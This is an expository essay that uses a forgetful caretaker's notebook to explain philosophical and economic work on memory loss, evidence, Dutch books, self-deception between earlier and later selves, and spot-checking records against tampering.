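The blog post *What if I went by the Sea?* applies this reasoning to the traveller who goes by sea. Suppose the guardians give her memories of a mountain journey but don't change her belief about which route she took. She knew the memories were coming, so she should dismiss them and stay confident that she came by sea. The post distinguishes this from a version in which the guardians also implant the belief.

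A second way to resist Arntzenius is to deny that the two travellers have the same evidence. *Memory, Belief and Time* (Weatherson 2015) uses a variant of Shangri La to argue that an agent's evidence can include retained facts about the past, and so does not depend only on how the agent is now. On a view like this, the mountain traveller could rely on her memories because they are genuine, even though a sea traveller with identical impressions could not.

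Schwarz has a counterexample to combining the idea that only genuine memories count as evidence with the rule that belief should follow present evidence. A treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, with equal probability. On Monday you see inside the red chest. If the treasure is there, the experimenter puts you overnight into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty. The same happens with the green chest on Tuesday. By Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is. If it is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine, so you should be almost certain of blue. If it is in the red chest, your only genuine memory is of the empty green one, so you should give blue a probability of 1/2. The same goes, with the colors swapped, if it is in the green chest. Your confidence in blue therefore rises from 1/3 to at least 1/2 wherever the treasure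 is, and a bookmaker can profit by selling you a bet against blue on Sunday and buying it back for less on Wednesday.

Schwarz's own answer is 1/3 for each chest, because your beliefs on Wednesday cannot depend on what you saw, so you should update as if you had learned nothing. The same reasoning would give 1/2 in a version of Shangri La where the guardians rewrite beliefs along with memories. So the dispute with Arntzenius concerns agents who can still keep their old belief. The caretaker's old belief is gone by morning, and she has to form a new one from the notebook.

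### How far should she trust the notebook?

Suppose the coal merchant has a key to the kitchen. The caretaker reads in the notebook that she still owes him for last month. Before reading it, she would have given this a probability of 1/2. If she does owe him, Monday's caretaker is sure to have written it down. If she does not, there is a probability t that the merchant has replaced her entry with one saying that she does.

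She would find this entry in every case where she owes the money, which has a probability of 1/2, and in a fraction t of the other cases, which has a probability of t/2. Her confidence that she owes it should therefore be

(1/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = 1/(1 + t).

This is 0.91 if t is 0.1, 0.67 if t is 0.5, and 0.5 if t is 1. When t is 1, her position is the same as the traveller's in Shangri La. The entry may be genuine, as the mountain traveller's memories are, but she would have found it there anyway.

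If her starting probability is p instead of 1/2, the formula becomes p/(p + (1 − p)t):

| Chance that a false claim replaces the truth | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1 | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| t = 0.5 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| t = 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If t is 1, reading the notebook doesn't change what she believes. If t is 0.1, a surprising entry still leaves her close to undecided. Lowering t, for example with a better lock on the kitchen door, makes every such entry more useful, including the ones nobody touched.

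The doubt applies only to entries that someone might want to forge. If she reads that she has paid the merchant, she can believe it, because he would never have forged that entry. Similarly, a traveller who arrived in Shangri La with memories of the sea could be certain that she had come by sea.

Erasing entries makes her notebook less informative but, unlike rewriting them, gives her no reason to doubt the entries that remain. Suppose nobody forges anything, but half of the entries recording a debt disappear. If she finds one, she can be certain that she owes the money. If she finds none, her probability of owing it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because she would always find no entry if she owed nothing, but only half the time if she owed the money.

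She also has to estimate t, and the entries can help. Suppose she thinks each monthly bill is as likely as not to have been paid, and that the merchant is equally likely to have left the notebook alone or changed every entry in his favour. If she finds one bill marked unpaid, she should be two-thirds confident that she owes it. But if she finds ten bills, all marked unpaid, her confidence in each should be barely above 1/2, because an untouched notebook would look like that only once in 1,024 times and the merchant has almost certainly altered it. If even one of the ten is marked paid, she can believe them all, unless the merchant might have left that entry in to avoid suspicion.

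A true entry can mislead a reader who does not know when she is reading it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, as Monton (2002) describes it, researchers wake Beauty on Monday and then give her a drug that makes her forget it. If a coin lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is, much as the absentminded driver cannot tell which intersection he has reached. If she found a note that read "the engineer comes tomorrow", she would not know whether to expect him. The caretaker therefore needs a date on each entry and a way to find out the current date.

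### Can someone profit from her forgetting?

David Christensen argued in 1991 that a sure loss does not always show irrationality. If two people disagree about the weather, each will bet against the other, and a bookmaker can charge them both a small fee for arranging it. Together they are certain to lose money, though neither is being irrational. The same is true of one person's earlier and later selves whenever their credences differ.

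Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, gives an example. A woman's credence that a certain day will be cloudy is 0.5 at one time and 0.9 at another. At 0.5 she is willing to pay £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if the day is not cloudy. At 0.9 she is keen to pay £9 for a ticket that pays £11 if it is. Her gains and losses are:

| | Cloudy | Not cloudy |
|---|---|---|
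| Bet against cloud, made at 0.5 | −£5 | +£5 |
| Bet on cloud, made at 0.9 | +£2 | −£9 |
| Total | −£3 | −£4 |

If her credence rose because she saw clouds gathering, the second bet was a sensible way to limit her losses. By then her expected loss from the first bet alone was £4, and the second bet reduced it to £3.10. She could have avoided the sure loss by never changing her mind, but nobody thinks that would have been more rational.

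Forgetting reverses the order. On Monday the caretaker hears a forecast for Wednesday that raises her credence in cloud to 0.9, so she bets on cloud. By Tuesday she has forgotten the forecast and her credence is back at 0.5, so she accepts the bet against cloud. She again loses £3 or £4. Bradley asks why no industry makes its money from forgetful people if they are so easy to exploit.

He answers that a rational forgetful agent would refuse the second bet if she knew how it fitted with the first. He calls a Dutch strategy explicit if, whenever the agent makes one of the bets, she knows the terms of all the others and that they form a Dutch strategy. Suppose Tuesday's caretaker knows that the bet against cloud would complete such a strategy. She can infer that Monday's self bet on cloud, and so must have been more confident of cloud than she is now. She also knows that Monday's self was better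 informed, because the only change since then is that she has forgotten something. She should therefore defer to Monday's self by adopting the earlier belief, or at least moving towards it.

At a credence of 0.5 in cloud, the bet against cloud only breaks even, so any increase makes it a bad bet. If she knows the terms of Monday's bet, she can work out that it was worth taking only at a credence of at least 9/11, or about 0.82. At that credence, the bet against cloud would lose her more than £3 on average.

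In practice she may forget the bet along with the forecast. Bradley points out that a bookmaker who had also forgotten would not know whether to offer her a bet for cloud or against it. A bookmaker who remembers can take her money, but only because he knows something she does not. People with perfect memories lose bets that way too, so her loss is bad luck rather than bad reasoning. To avoid such losses she should record her bets as well as her beliefs, because a betting ticket is evidence of what she believed when she placed the bet. The traveller could likewise tell which road she took from the ticket in her pocket if she knew how the bookmaker chose which bets to offer, so the guardians would have to take the ticket to keep her from knowing.

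Deference doesn't protect an agent from a guaranteed loss when neither self regards the other as better placed to judge. Bradley imagines someone who expects to take a drug that makes people think it is cloudy. Before taking it, she distrusts her later opinion. Afterwards, she has forgotten the drug and thinks her earlier opinion was irrational. A simpler case is a conversion, religious or otherwise, after which she draws different conclusions from the same evidence. Each self thinks the other is mistaken, so each can know that their bets together guarantee a loss and still find its own bet worth making. Bradley suggests that an agent is coherent over time if its selves agree on which of them is better placed to judge and the other defers.

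The caretaker can usually still meet this standard after an erasure. She reasons as she did on Monday and knows she has lost information, so both selves agree that Monday's self knew more about Monday. Rewriting her memory or her notebook can prevent this. If someone gives her a false memory of the forecast, she notices no gap and has no reason to defer to anyone. If someone alters the notebook instead, she defers to the forger rather than to Monday's self.

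### When to defer forwards and when to defer backwards

Reflection gives the wrong answer for anyone who expects to forget. William Talbott gave an example in 1991. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will later forget this meal but remember that you eat spaghetti one night in ten. Your future credence that you had spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.1. By reflection, your credence should also be 0.1 now, even though you can see the spaghetti in front of you.

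Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, repairs the principle with a condition. You should follow reflection only if you are certain that your future self will conditionalize, and will do so on true evidence. Few people can be certain of that, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which you expect your later credence r to exceed what your evidence would support. On the mountain road, the traveller expects a later credence of 0.5 when her evidence supports 1, so D is −0.5 and the right credence is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

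Briggs's formula also covers partial distrust. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows it and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so the evidence supports a credence of only 0.95, and D is 0.05. If you learn today that you will later be certain of heads, your credence in heads today should be 0.95. A caretaker who expects to be too trusting tomorrow could correct for it in the same way.

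Briggs thinks the Dutch strategy against people who break reflection exposes self-doubt, which need not be a fault. To tell self-doubt from incoherence, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks whether they would lose money in every possible situation, including those in which the agent would never have made them. The bets against someone who breaks conditionalization would, assuming that she cannot be mistaken about her evidence. The bets against someone who breaks reflection would pay off in some situations, and they form a Dutch strategy only because of what she would believe, and therefore bet, in the others. She can coherently suspect that she will reason incoherently tomorrow, and she may well be right.

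Briggs still counts the forgetting itself as a failure to conditionalize, and therefore as incoherent, though sometimes unavoidable. Schwarz holds that an ideally rational agent would never forget, but allows that it can be rational for creatures with limited minds to do so. Bradley's standard is more useful to the caretaker because she can meet it by deferring to the self who had Monday's evidence, even though she can't keep that evidence.

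The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, developing an idea of Michael Titelbaum's, has stated a backward-looking principle for such cases. It is reflection with the times reversed:

Cr₁(A | the earlier credences were Cr₀) = Cr₀(A).

The principle of deferring to an earlier self applies when the agent thinks that self was in a better position to judge, for example because she has since forgotten something, been drinking or slept badly, while van Fraassen's principle applies when she thinks her later self will be in a better position, for example because she will have learned something. Both can apply to the same change only if her credences stay the same.

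If the agent doesn't know what she used to think, her credence should be an average of the credences she might have had, each weighted by how likely she now thinks it is that she had it. Suppose the caretaker thinks there is a 70% chance that Monday's self was 90% sure the roof was sound, and a 30% chance that she was 20% sure. Her credence should now be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Spohn points out that it would be incoherent to guess that your dentist's appointment is on Wednesday while thinking that yesterday, before you forgot, you were quite sure it was on Tuesday.

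By Tuesday afternoon, however, the caretaker has usually forgotten some things and learned others. Monday's self knew about Monday's tests and Tuesday's self knows about last night's rain, so neither is simply better informed. Spohn suggests that she adopt the credence she would have reached if she had kept the old evidence and added the new. He does not claim a general method for working this out. It is easy enough if Monday's self recorded her evidence, such as the well-test score, but if she wrote down only her conclusion, Tuesday's self has to guess how much new evidence that conclusion should withstand.

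### An agent that has only the diary

These principles treat an earlier self rather like another person whose opinion is worth considering. The forum post *person moments make sense of anthropics* fully accepts this view, holding that after a forced loss of memory, an agent should update on its past self's credences as it would on any other information. Brian Hedden, who thinks rationality concerns only an agent's perspective at a given moment, is also willing to treat past selves this way. Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, argues that the comparison with another person fails for ordinary memory, though it holds for a diary.

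A detective concludes from some clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later he reports this to the chief of police without calling the clues to mind. According to Barnett, whether the detective's belief is justified still depends on whether the clues were good. The chief does not know the clues, so whether his belief is justified depends on his reasons for thinking the detective sincere and reliable. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case and reads in his old diary that Plum did it. He is now in the chief's position, even though he wrote the entry himself.

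Barnett's reason is that memory normally preserves a belief together with its grounds. When you recall a friend's name, you turn your attention to something you believed all along, rather than forming a new belief on the evidence that a name came to mind. The detective forms a new belief when he reads his diary, and his ground for it is that he found it there.

Remembering a belief differs from reading it in a record when the belief was badly founded. Suppose you accepted one claim on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones, and on Wednesday you remember both. Only the first belief is justified, and you can give up the second because you still have access to your bad reasons. Now suppose you have forgotten everything and find both claims in your diary without their reasons. It would be irrational to believe one and doubt the other, since you know nothing that favours either.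 Even if you are to blame for the bad entry because you wrote it, you still can't tell which entry it is.

Everything the caretaker believes about her earlier days in the house comes either from written records, like the detective's belief from the diary, or from physical traces such as wet paint. She therefore needs present reasons to think that the writer was honest and competent and that nobody has changed the pages. A note in the notebook that it is reliable would add little, because a forger could write that too. Her knowledge of her own habits and what she can see around the house are better evidence. Barnett leaves open whether people may trust a source by default when they have no reason to doubt it. If they may, the caretaker can begin each day by trusting her notebook, except on matters that concern a merchant with a key. She must also treat entries alike when she cannot tell them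 apart, so one error counts against every entry that she might have made in the same way.

Some philosophers would say that the caretaker's notebook can be part of her mind, and not only a source she consults. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if a man named Otto, who has chronic memory loss, uses his notebook constantly enough, its contents count as his beliefs even before he looks them up. Barnett doubts that a notebook works enough like memory for this, but accepts that if it did, Otto would believe the museum is on 53rd Street for his original reason, that someone he trusted told him so, and not because he read it in his notebook. The caretaker might claim the same for things she looks up every day without a thought, such as where to turn off the water. But counting the notebook as part of her mind wouldn't help with the coal bill. A merchant who altered the entry would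 have tampered with her mind, and the entry would be just as likely to be false.

An agent can recover part of what memory would have given it by writing down its evidence along with its conclusion. A detective who lost his memory after doing this would still have to trust that he had copied the clues accurately and that nobody had changed them since, but he could judge for himself whether they pointed to the suspect he had named.

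## Why would a self deceive its own successors?

The caretaker has better access to her notebook than the coal merchant does, and she may also have a motive for falsifying it, though only if her selves want different things. For example, if Monday's caretaker expects Tuesday's caretaker to give up on a job too soon because of present bias, she may gain by keeping discouraging news from her successor.

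Suppose an old pump needs repairing on Tuesday. An attempt takes 4 units of effort that day, and success brings 10 units of benefit later. If the chance of success is p, Monday's caretaker values the attempt at 10p − 4, so she favours it when p is above 0.4. (As with the boiler, this leaves out the factor by which she discounts both amounts.) Tuesday's caretaker counts the later benefit at only 0.7 of its value, so she makes the attempt only if 7p is more than 4, which requires p to be above 4/7, or about 0.571. When p is between these two thresholds, Monday's caretaker wants Tuesday's to attempt a repair that Tuesday's would choose to skip.

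On Monday an engineer inspects the pump. If it is sound, the repair has a 0.8 chance of success, and he leaves no note. If he finds a crack, the chance is only 0.5, and he leaves a note reporting it. Trying to repair the cracked pump is still worth 1 to Monday's caretaker, but Tuesday's caretaker will refuse to try if she reads the note. Monday's caretaker is therefore tempted to burn the note and paint over the crack.

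Bénabou and Tirole modeled this motive in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002). They wanted to explain how a rational person could deceive herself, which had puzzled philosophers because, as Sartre objected, she would apparently have to know something and not know it at once. Bénabou and Tirole answer this objection by separating the two states in time, so that an earlier self knows the news and a later one does not.

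### Choosing not to know

Monday's caretaker can also keep news from her successor by never obtaining it. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, studied a person with time-inconsistent preferences who decides whether to consume something that affects her future welfare. She can learn how large the effect is without effort or expense, but she cannot commit her later selves to any pattern of consumption or learning. In some equilibria she deliberately stops learning before she is sure of the answer. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that these equilibria are better for her selves than the one in which she learns everything. For example, a person who avoids cigarettes because she overestimates their risks has a reason not to look up the true figures.

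The same reasoning applies to the pump if Monday's caretaker can cancel the inspection. Suppose the pump is as likely to be sound as cracked. Without an inspection, Tuesday's caretaker puts the chance of success at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 and makes the attempt, which is worth 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 to Monday's caretaker. With an inspection and an honest report, Tuesday's caretaker makes the attempt only if the pump is sound, which is worth an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 to Monday's caretaker. Monday's caretaker would therefore do better to cancel the inspection, even if it were free.

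If the pump has only a 20% chance of being sound, she should let the engineer in. Without his report, Tuesday's caretaker would put the chance of success at 0.56 and do nothing. With it, she would repair the sound pumps, for an average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Bénabou and Tirole find more generally that someone too doubtful to act can only gain from information about her prospects, while someone confident enough to act may lose by it. They use this to explain why people sometimes handicap themselves. In some experiments, people with fragile confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test, which meant a bad score would reveal little about their ability.

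Ignorance can also help a self indulge in ways that harm its successors. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of subjects ignored free information about calories, and those most at risk ate significantly more as a result.

### Hiding news from a reader who expects it

Once the engineer has found a crack, Monday's caretaker can no longer choose ignorance, but she can still hide the evidence by burning the slip and painting over the crack. Suppose this leaves her worse off by 0.5, in the same units. Tuesday's caretaker then finds no slip, but she reasons as Monday's did, so she can work out how often Monday's caretaker would have hidden a crack.

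Bénabou and Tirole assume that a person understands her own motives in this way. They also assume that she can lose bad news but not invent it, so a later self always believes any bad news that reaches her. A cheerful note would not help, because Monday's caretaker could write that the pump is sound whether the news was good or bad.

Let q be the probability that the pump is sound and h the probability that Monday's caretaker hides a crack. If Tuesday's caretaker finds no slip, then by the same formula as for the coal bill, the probability that the pump is sound is

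r = q/(q + (1 − q)h),

and the repair has a 0.5 + 0.3r chance of success.

If q is 0.5 and Monday's caretaker hides every crack, r is also 0.5. The chance of success is then 0.65, which is above 0.571, so Tuesday's caretaker makes the attempt, even though she knows she would have found no slip regardless of what the engineer discovered. Monday's caretaker gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from each crack she hides, so she has no reason to change her policy.

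If q is 0.2, always hiding does not work, because the chance of success is only 0.56. Tuesday's caretaker does nothing, and Monday's caretaker has wasted her 0.5. Always reporting isn't stable either. Tuesday's caretaker would then take a missing slip as proof that the pump was sound and make the attempt, so Monday's caretaker could gain by hiding a crack.

In the only equilibrium, both selves randomise. Monday's caretaker hides cracks just often enough to make Tuesday's caretaker indifferent between trying and not trying. This requires 0.5 + 0.3r = 4/7, so r = 5/21, and the formula for r then gives h = 0.8. When Tuesday's caretaker finds no slip, she tries with a probability w that makes Monday's caretaker indifferent between hiding a crack and reporting it. Hiding is worth w × 1 − 0.5, so w = 0.5.

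A self that finds no slip therefore leaves the pump alone half the time, even when it is sound. A sound pump would be worth 4 to a caretaker who could trust the missing slip, but here it is worth only 2. Bénabou and Tirole call this the loss from self-distrust, and compare the person who suffers it to a ruler whose entourage dares not bring him bad news. The average values, seen from before the inspection, are:

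| | 50% chance that the pump is sound | 20% chance that the pump is sound |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 2.5 | 0 |
| Inspection, every crack reported | 2 | 0.8 |
| Inspection, cracks may be hidden | 2.25 | 0.4 |

When the pump has a 50% chance of being sound, being able to hide cracks is worth 0.25 to her. When the chance is 20%, it halves the value of the inspection. The selves who find cracks gain nothing on average by hiding them, and the selves with sound pumps bear the whole loss. The loss would grow if cracks were easier to hide. If hiding a crack lowered a self's payoff by only 0.1, a self that found no slip would make the attempt only one time in ten.

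Tuesday's caretaker would do better if she were gullible. If she always took a missing slip as good news, she would always make the attempt, and the average with a 20% chance of a sound pump would rise to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2. Partial gullibility would be enough, since even if Monday's caretaker hid every crack, Tuesday's would still try as long as she allowed for less than four-fifths of the hiding. Human readers may often be this gullible, since *Selective Memory Equilibrium* cites evidence that people are partly or completely unaware of their memory biases.

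### Habits of honesty and habits of concealment

In these examples, an attempt is always worth making from Monday's point of view, so hiding a crack cannot make Tuesday's caretaker overconfident. In Bénabou and Tirole's full model, the effort varies, and a self that doesn't know the bad news may take on a job even the earlier self would have advised against.

This can make both honesty and concealment self-sustaining. Suppose hiding takes no effort, the pump has a 50% chance of being sound, and the repair takes 4 units of effort on one day in four and 5.5 on the others. Before deciding, Tuesday's caretaker sees how much effort the repair would take that day.

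If the later self expects Monday's self to report every crack, she infers a 0.8 chance of success from a missing slip. She then makes the attempt even when it costs 5.5, because her expected gain is 7 × 0.8 = 5.6. By hiding a crack, Monday's self would therefore gain 1 on one day in four and lose 0.5 on the other three, an average loss of 0.125, so she reports it.

If Tuesday's caretaker expects Monday's to hide every crack, she takes a missing slip to mean only a 0.65 chance of success, and she makes the attempt only when it costs 4. Hiding cracks then carries no risk of making her overconfident, so Monday's caretaker hides them all. The honest habit is worth about 1.44 on average and the concealing habit about 0.63, but a caretaker with the concealing habit cannot escape it by changing her behaviour on a single day.

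Bénabou and Tirole prove a general version of this result for the case where hiding bad news takes no effort. A person with mild present bias always remembers bad news, and a person with severe present bias always represses it. For present bias between these levels, there are three equilibria: one honest, one fully repressive and one partly repressive. They suggest that a friend or therapist can help someone move to a better equilibrium.

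Their model also shows how most people could overrate themselves without reasoning badly. In the version of the pump example where the pump has a 20% chance of being sound and hiding costs 0.5, the caretaker reads a slip in 16 weeks out of a hundred and judges the repair correctly. In another 64 weeks, Monday's self has hidden a crack, and Tuesday's self puts the chance of success at 0.571 when it is really 0.5. In the other 20, the pump is sound, and she puts the chance at 0.571 when it is really 0.8. She is too optimistic in most weeks, but her few pessimistic errors are larger, so the two kinds of error cancel out on average.

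An earlier self sometimes wants to hide good news. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a student who plays down her good grades before an exam she only has to pass, because knowing that she is able might tempt her to stop working. Similarly, if the caretaker needs the house to pass an inspection on Friday, Monday's self might not write in the notebook that it would nearly pass already. To correct for her own bias, a later self therefore has to ask which belief would have made her work harder, rather than just assume that things are worse than the notebook suggests.

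### Can a sceptical reader force disclosure?

Hagenbach and Koessler reach a more hopeful result in *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent* (2021; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2022). In their model, the two selves would choose the same action if they held the same belief, so neither expects the other to be lazy. The earlier self may still want to hide information because some beliefs are more pleasant than others, such as the belief that one is moral or has a bright future.

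The selves can nonetheless end up recording everything, because good news can also leave a record in this model. Each possible state of the world has its own message, which the earlier self can send only if that state is true. In the caretaker's house, it is as if the engineer signed a certificate whenever he found the pump sound. Monday's caretaker would always leave the certificate on the table, because it would guarantee her the full 4. If Tuesday's caretaker found neither a certificate nor a slip, she would conclude that the pump was cracked and leave it alone, so Monday's caretaker would have no reason to give up 0.5 to hide a crack.

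The argument also works with more than two possibilities. Suppose the engineer issues certificates graded from 1 to 10, and Tuesday's caretaker assumes the grade is 1 when she finds no certificate. If Monday's caretaker always wants her successor to believe the grade is higher, she will leave any certificate graded 2 or above for her successor to find, and she gains nothing by hiding a 1. Hagenbach and Koessler prove that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists for several broad classes of preferences. Such an equilibrium may not exist for unusual preferences, such as those of a person who dislikes believing the truth whatever it is. They also don't rule out equilibria with less disclosure.

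But this scepticism depends on notes never going missing by accident. Suppose the pump has a 50% chance of being sound, and one certificate or slip in ten blows away. If Monday's caretaker never hid anything, Tuesday's caretaker would learn nothing about the pump from a missing paper. She would put the chance of success at 0.65 and make the attempt, so Monday's caretaker would gain by hiding a crack. In equilibrium, Monday's caretaker hides about 24% of the cracks whose slips have not already blown away, and Tuesday's caretaker tries half the time when she finds no paper.

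Hagenbach and Koessler prove that accidents of this kind, however rare, rule out full disclosure when the possible states form a continuous range and beliefs affect well-being directly. If the earlier self recorded everything she could, the later self would treat a missing note as average news. An earlier self whose news was slightly below average could then gain by leaving no note. Her successor would be happier believing the news was average, and the error would be too small to harm her decision much.

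Even if recording rarely fails, an agent can hide a lot from its successors, because a missing note might be an accident. In one of Hagenbach and Koessler's examples, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent always prefers to believe that the state is higher. If recording fails with probability f, she hides every state below √f/(1 + √f). When f is 1%, she hides roughly the worst 9% of states. Notes are then missing 10% of the time, and nine in ten of the missing notes are ones she chose not to write.

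When a wrong decision would be very harmful, the agent may record both the best and the worst news and hide only the news in between. For example, the caretaker might record a crack that could flood the cellar but leave out one that would only take a tedious afternoon to fix.

Erasure makes innocent explanations for a missing entry more plausible. Someone with a continuous memory may recall whether she was too tired to write anything last night. The caretaker finds an empty page and cannot tell whether she fell asleep or kept something from herself.

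### Do people forget what they would rather not know?

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on their performance in an intelligence test and measured their beliefs about it either soon afterwards or a month later. Positive feedback had a lasting effect on beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded, and people also recalled negative feedback less well. The bias was smaller when Zimmermann paid people for accurate beliefs. This is roughly what Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts, although people might also forget bad feedback simply because it is unpleasant, rather than to motivate themselves.

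The evidence that people forget their own dishonesty is weaker. In 2016 Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino reported nine studies of what they called "unethical amnesia", meaning that memories of unethical acts become less clear and vivid over time. In *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions* (2018), Stanley, Yang and De Brigard pointed out that only one of the nine studies measured whether the memories were accurate. The other eight measured what remembering felt like, but a memory can feel dim and still be accurate.

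In the study that did measure accuracy, participants read a story about a chemistry exam and imagined themselves as the main character, who either cheated or did not. A week later they answered 18 true-or-false questions about details that both versions shared. Those who had imagined cheating got almost one fewer right on average, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

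Stanley and colleagues ran this study again with more than twice as many participants. They then repeated it while also asking how easily people could imagine the story and how wrong they thought cheating was. In their last study they replaced the exam with a driver who damages a parked car and either leaves a note or drives off. The average scores out of 18 were:

| Study | Participants | Imagined acting ethically | Imagined acting unethically |
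|---|---|---|---|
| Kouchaki and Gino | 88 | 15.23 | 14.37 |
| Exam story, repeated | 228 | 12.52 | 13.15 |
| Exam story, with extra questions | 232 | 13.24 | 13.15 |
| Parked car | 228 | 12.68 | 13.11 |

None of the three new differences was significant, and two were in the opposite direction. The result was the same among people who found the story easy to imagine and thought the act was wrong. FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication of Kouchaki and Gino's work, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024.

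The participants in these studies had not really cheated or damaged a car, so they had little reason to forget. People may still forget misdeeds they actually committed. But Stanley and colleagues cite interviews with 105 convicted criminals, half of whom had repeated intrusive memories of their crimes.

Zimmermann's results are more relevant to the caretaker because the feedback was about the participants themselves. But all these experiments tested ordinary memory, which people control only partly. The caretaker's memory will be erased anyway, so she can deceive her successor just by leaving the bad news out of the notebook.

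### Taking away the reason to hide

Charles Darwin found that he forgot facts that contradicted his theories more readily than those that supported them, so he made it a rule to write down each unwelcome fact "without fail and at once". Bénabou and Tirole quote this rule as an example of a commitment to honesty that can make a person better off.

The caretaker has the best reason to adopt such a rule on Sunday, before the engineer comes. If the pump has a 20% chance of being sound, honest reporting is worth 0.8 to her and the freedom to hide cracks only 0.4. But once the engineer has found a crack, Monday's caretaker will be tempted to break the rule. In a later paper, *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) point out that rules about keeping records must be self-enforcing, like the rules of behaviour they support.

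Sunday's caretaker can help by asking the engineer to send a copy of his findings to the neighbour, who will bring it round on Tuesday morning. Bénabou and Tirole similarly suggest that friends can keep the facts a person has a motive to forget. The arrangement can work even if Monday's caretaker is still able to hide a crack. She never gains more than 1 by hiding it, so she will report it if hiding it would lose her more than that.

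Sunday's caretaker should also ask for a written result whether the news is good or bad. She can write "Monday: engineer's verdict on the pump" in the notebook and leave a space beneath it for the engineer to fill in himself, so a blank no longer looks like good news. If she has him do it before he leaves the house, the space is less likely to be blank just because she fell asleep or lost the pen.

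If the pump has a 50% chance of being sound, this honesty lowers her average from 2.25, which she would get by hiding cracks, to 2. But she would do better than either by cancelling the inspection, which is worth 2.5. Her successor can then believe the entry "no inspection this week", and the notebook stays credible for the weeks when she needs it.

She can also remove the conflict that makes her want to hide anything. After reading about a crack, Tuesday's caretaker values attempting the repair at 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. If she knows that she has left a deposit of slightly more than 0.5 with the neighbour, as she did for the boiler, she will try anyway. She never loses the deposit, and the average value is 2.5 when the pump has a 50% chance of being sound and 1.6 when it has a 20% chance. Monday's caretaker can then leave the engineer's slip on the kitchen table, because it will not stop her successor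 from trying.

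## How can an agent check its records when it has almost no reliable memory?

A deposit can remove the caretaker's motive for falsifying the notebook, but the coal merchant has a key to the kitchen and could still falsify it. Suppose the notebook has 10,000 entries after many years. The caretaker can check an entry by comparing it with something outside the notebook, such as a meter, a receipt or the neighbour's recollection. She can't check every entry in one morning, and by the next day she will have forgotten the results. But she can spot-check the notebook, which means verifying a random sample of its entries.

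### What a sample can find

If a share f of the entries is false, k random checks miss all the false ones with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. When 1% are false, 300 checks find at least one of them about 95% of the time, and 460 checks about 99% of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the notebook. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use the figure of 460 in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* for a file of 10,000 blocks that a customer has stored with a company. The customer checks because the company may have thrown away rarely opened data or may be hiding an accidental loss.

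Sampling is much worse at finding a single targeted change. If the merchant has altered only the line about his own bill, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it, and the caretaker would need 9,500 checks for a 95% chance.

Forgetting makes this worse. If the caretaker could remember which entries she had checked, she would get through the notebook in 1,000 days at ten entries a day. Instead, she picks ten at random each morning, so after 1,000 days there is still a 37% chance that she has never looked at the merchant's line. She could mark her place with a bookmark, but the merchant could move it.

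Ateniese and colleagues deal with small changes by adding an error-correcting code, which is extra data from which a reader can rebuild lost entries. For example, if the records include a weekly total and one of that week's expenses is illegible, the caretaker can recover it by subtracting the others from the total. The merchant then has to spoil two figures from the same week to destroy anything. He can do this easily if he knows which figures belong together, and a sample would probably still miss the damage. They therefore shuffle and encrypt the extra data to hide the groups. An attacker then has to do a lot of damage to be sure of destroying anything, and a sample will probably reveal that much damage. With reasonable settings, they report, this improves the guarantee from about one failure in a hundred to one in ten billion. But the shuffling depends on a secret key, and the caretaker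 would need somewhere to keep it overnight.

### When is a check worth making?

If errors are accidental, a check is worth making when

(chance of an error) × (chance that the check reveals it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check.

Suppose 1% of entries are wrong, a check reveals 90% of errors, and the trip to check an entry is a loss of 1. If the entry "gas is off at the main" is wrong, the loss is 500, so checking it is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 500 = 4.5, and she should go down to the cellar to check. If the entry is about where she left her umbrella and the loss is 5, checking is worth only 0.045, so she should not make the trip.

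The merchant's errors are not accidental, because he decides whether to alter a bill by considering how likely she is to check it. Let G be his gain if she doesn't notice and F his loss if she catches him. If she checks with probability r and a check always exposes a false bill, then altering one is worth (1 − r)G − rF to him. This is zero when

r = G/(G + F).

If G is 20 and F is 180, she can deter him by checking slightly more than 10% of his bills. If a check catches a false bill only half the time, she has to check slightly more than 20%.

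But no individual self wants to check. Suppose a check costs her 1 and an undetected false bill costs her 20. If the merchant is always honest, checking is wasted effort, so each self would rather skip it, and then the merchant has no reason to stay honest. In equilibrium, he falsifies 5% of the bills, she checks 10%, and she loses an average of 1 per bill. If Sunday's caretaker could commit her successors to checking just over 10%, he would stop falsifying bills, and she would lose only about 0.1 per bill. She could pay the neighbour to check bills at random, and tell the merchant.

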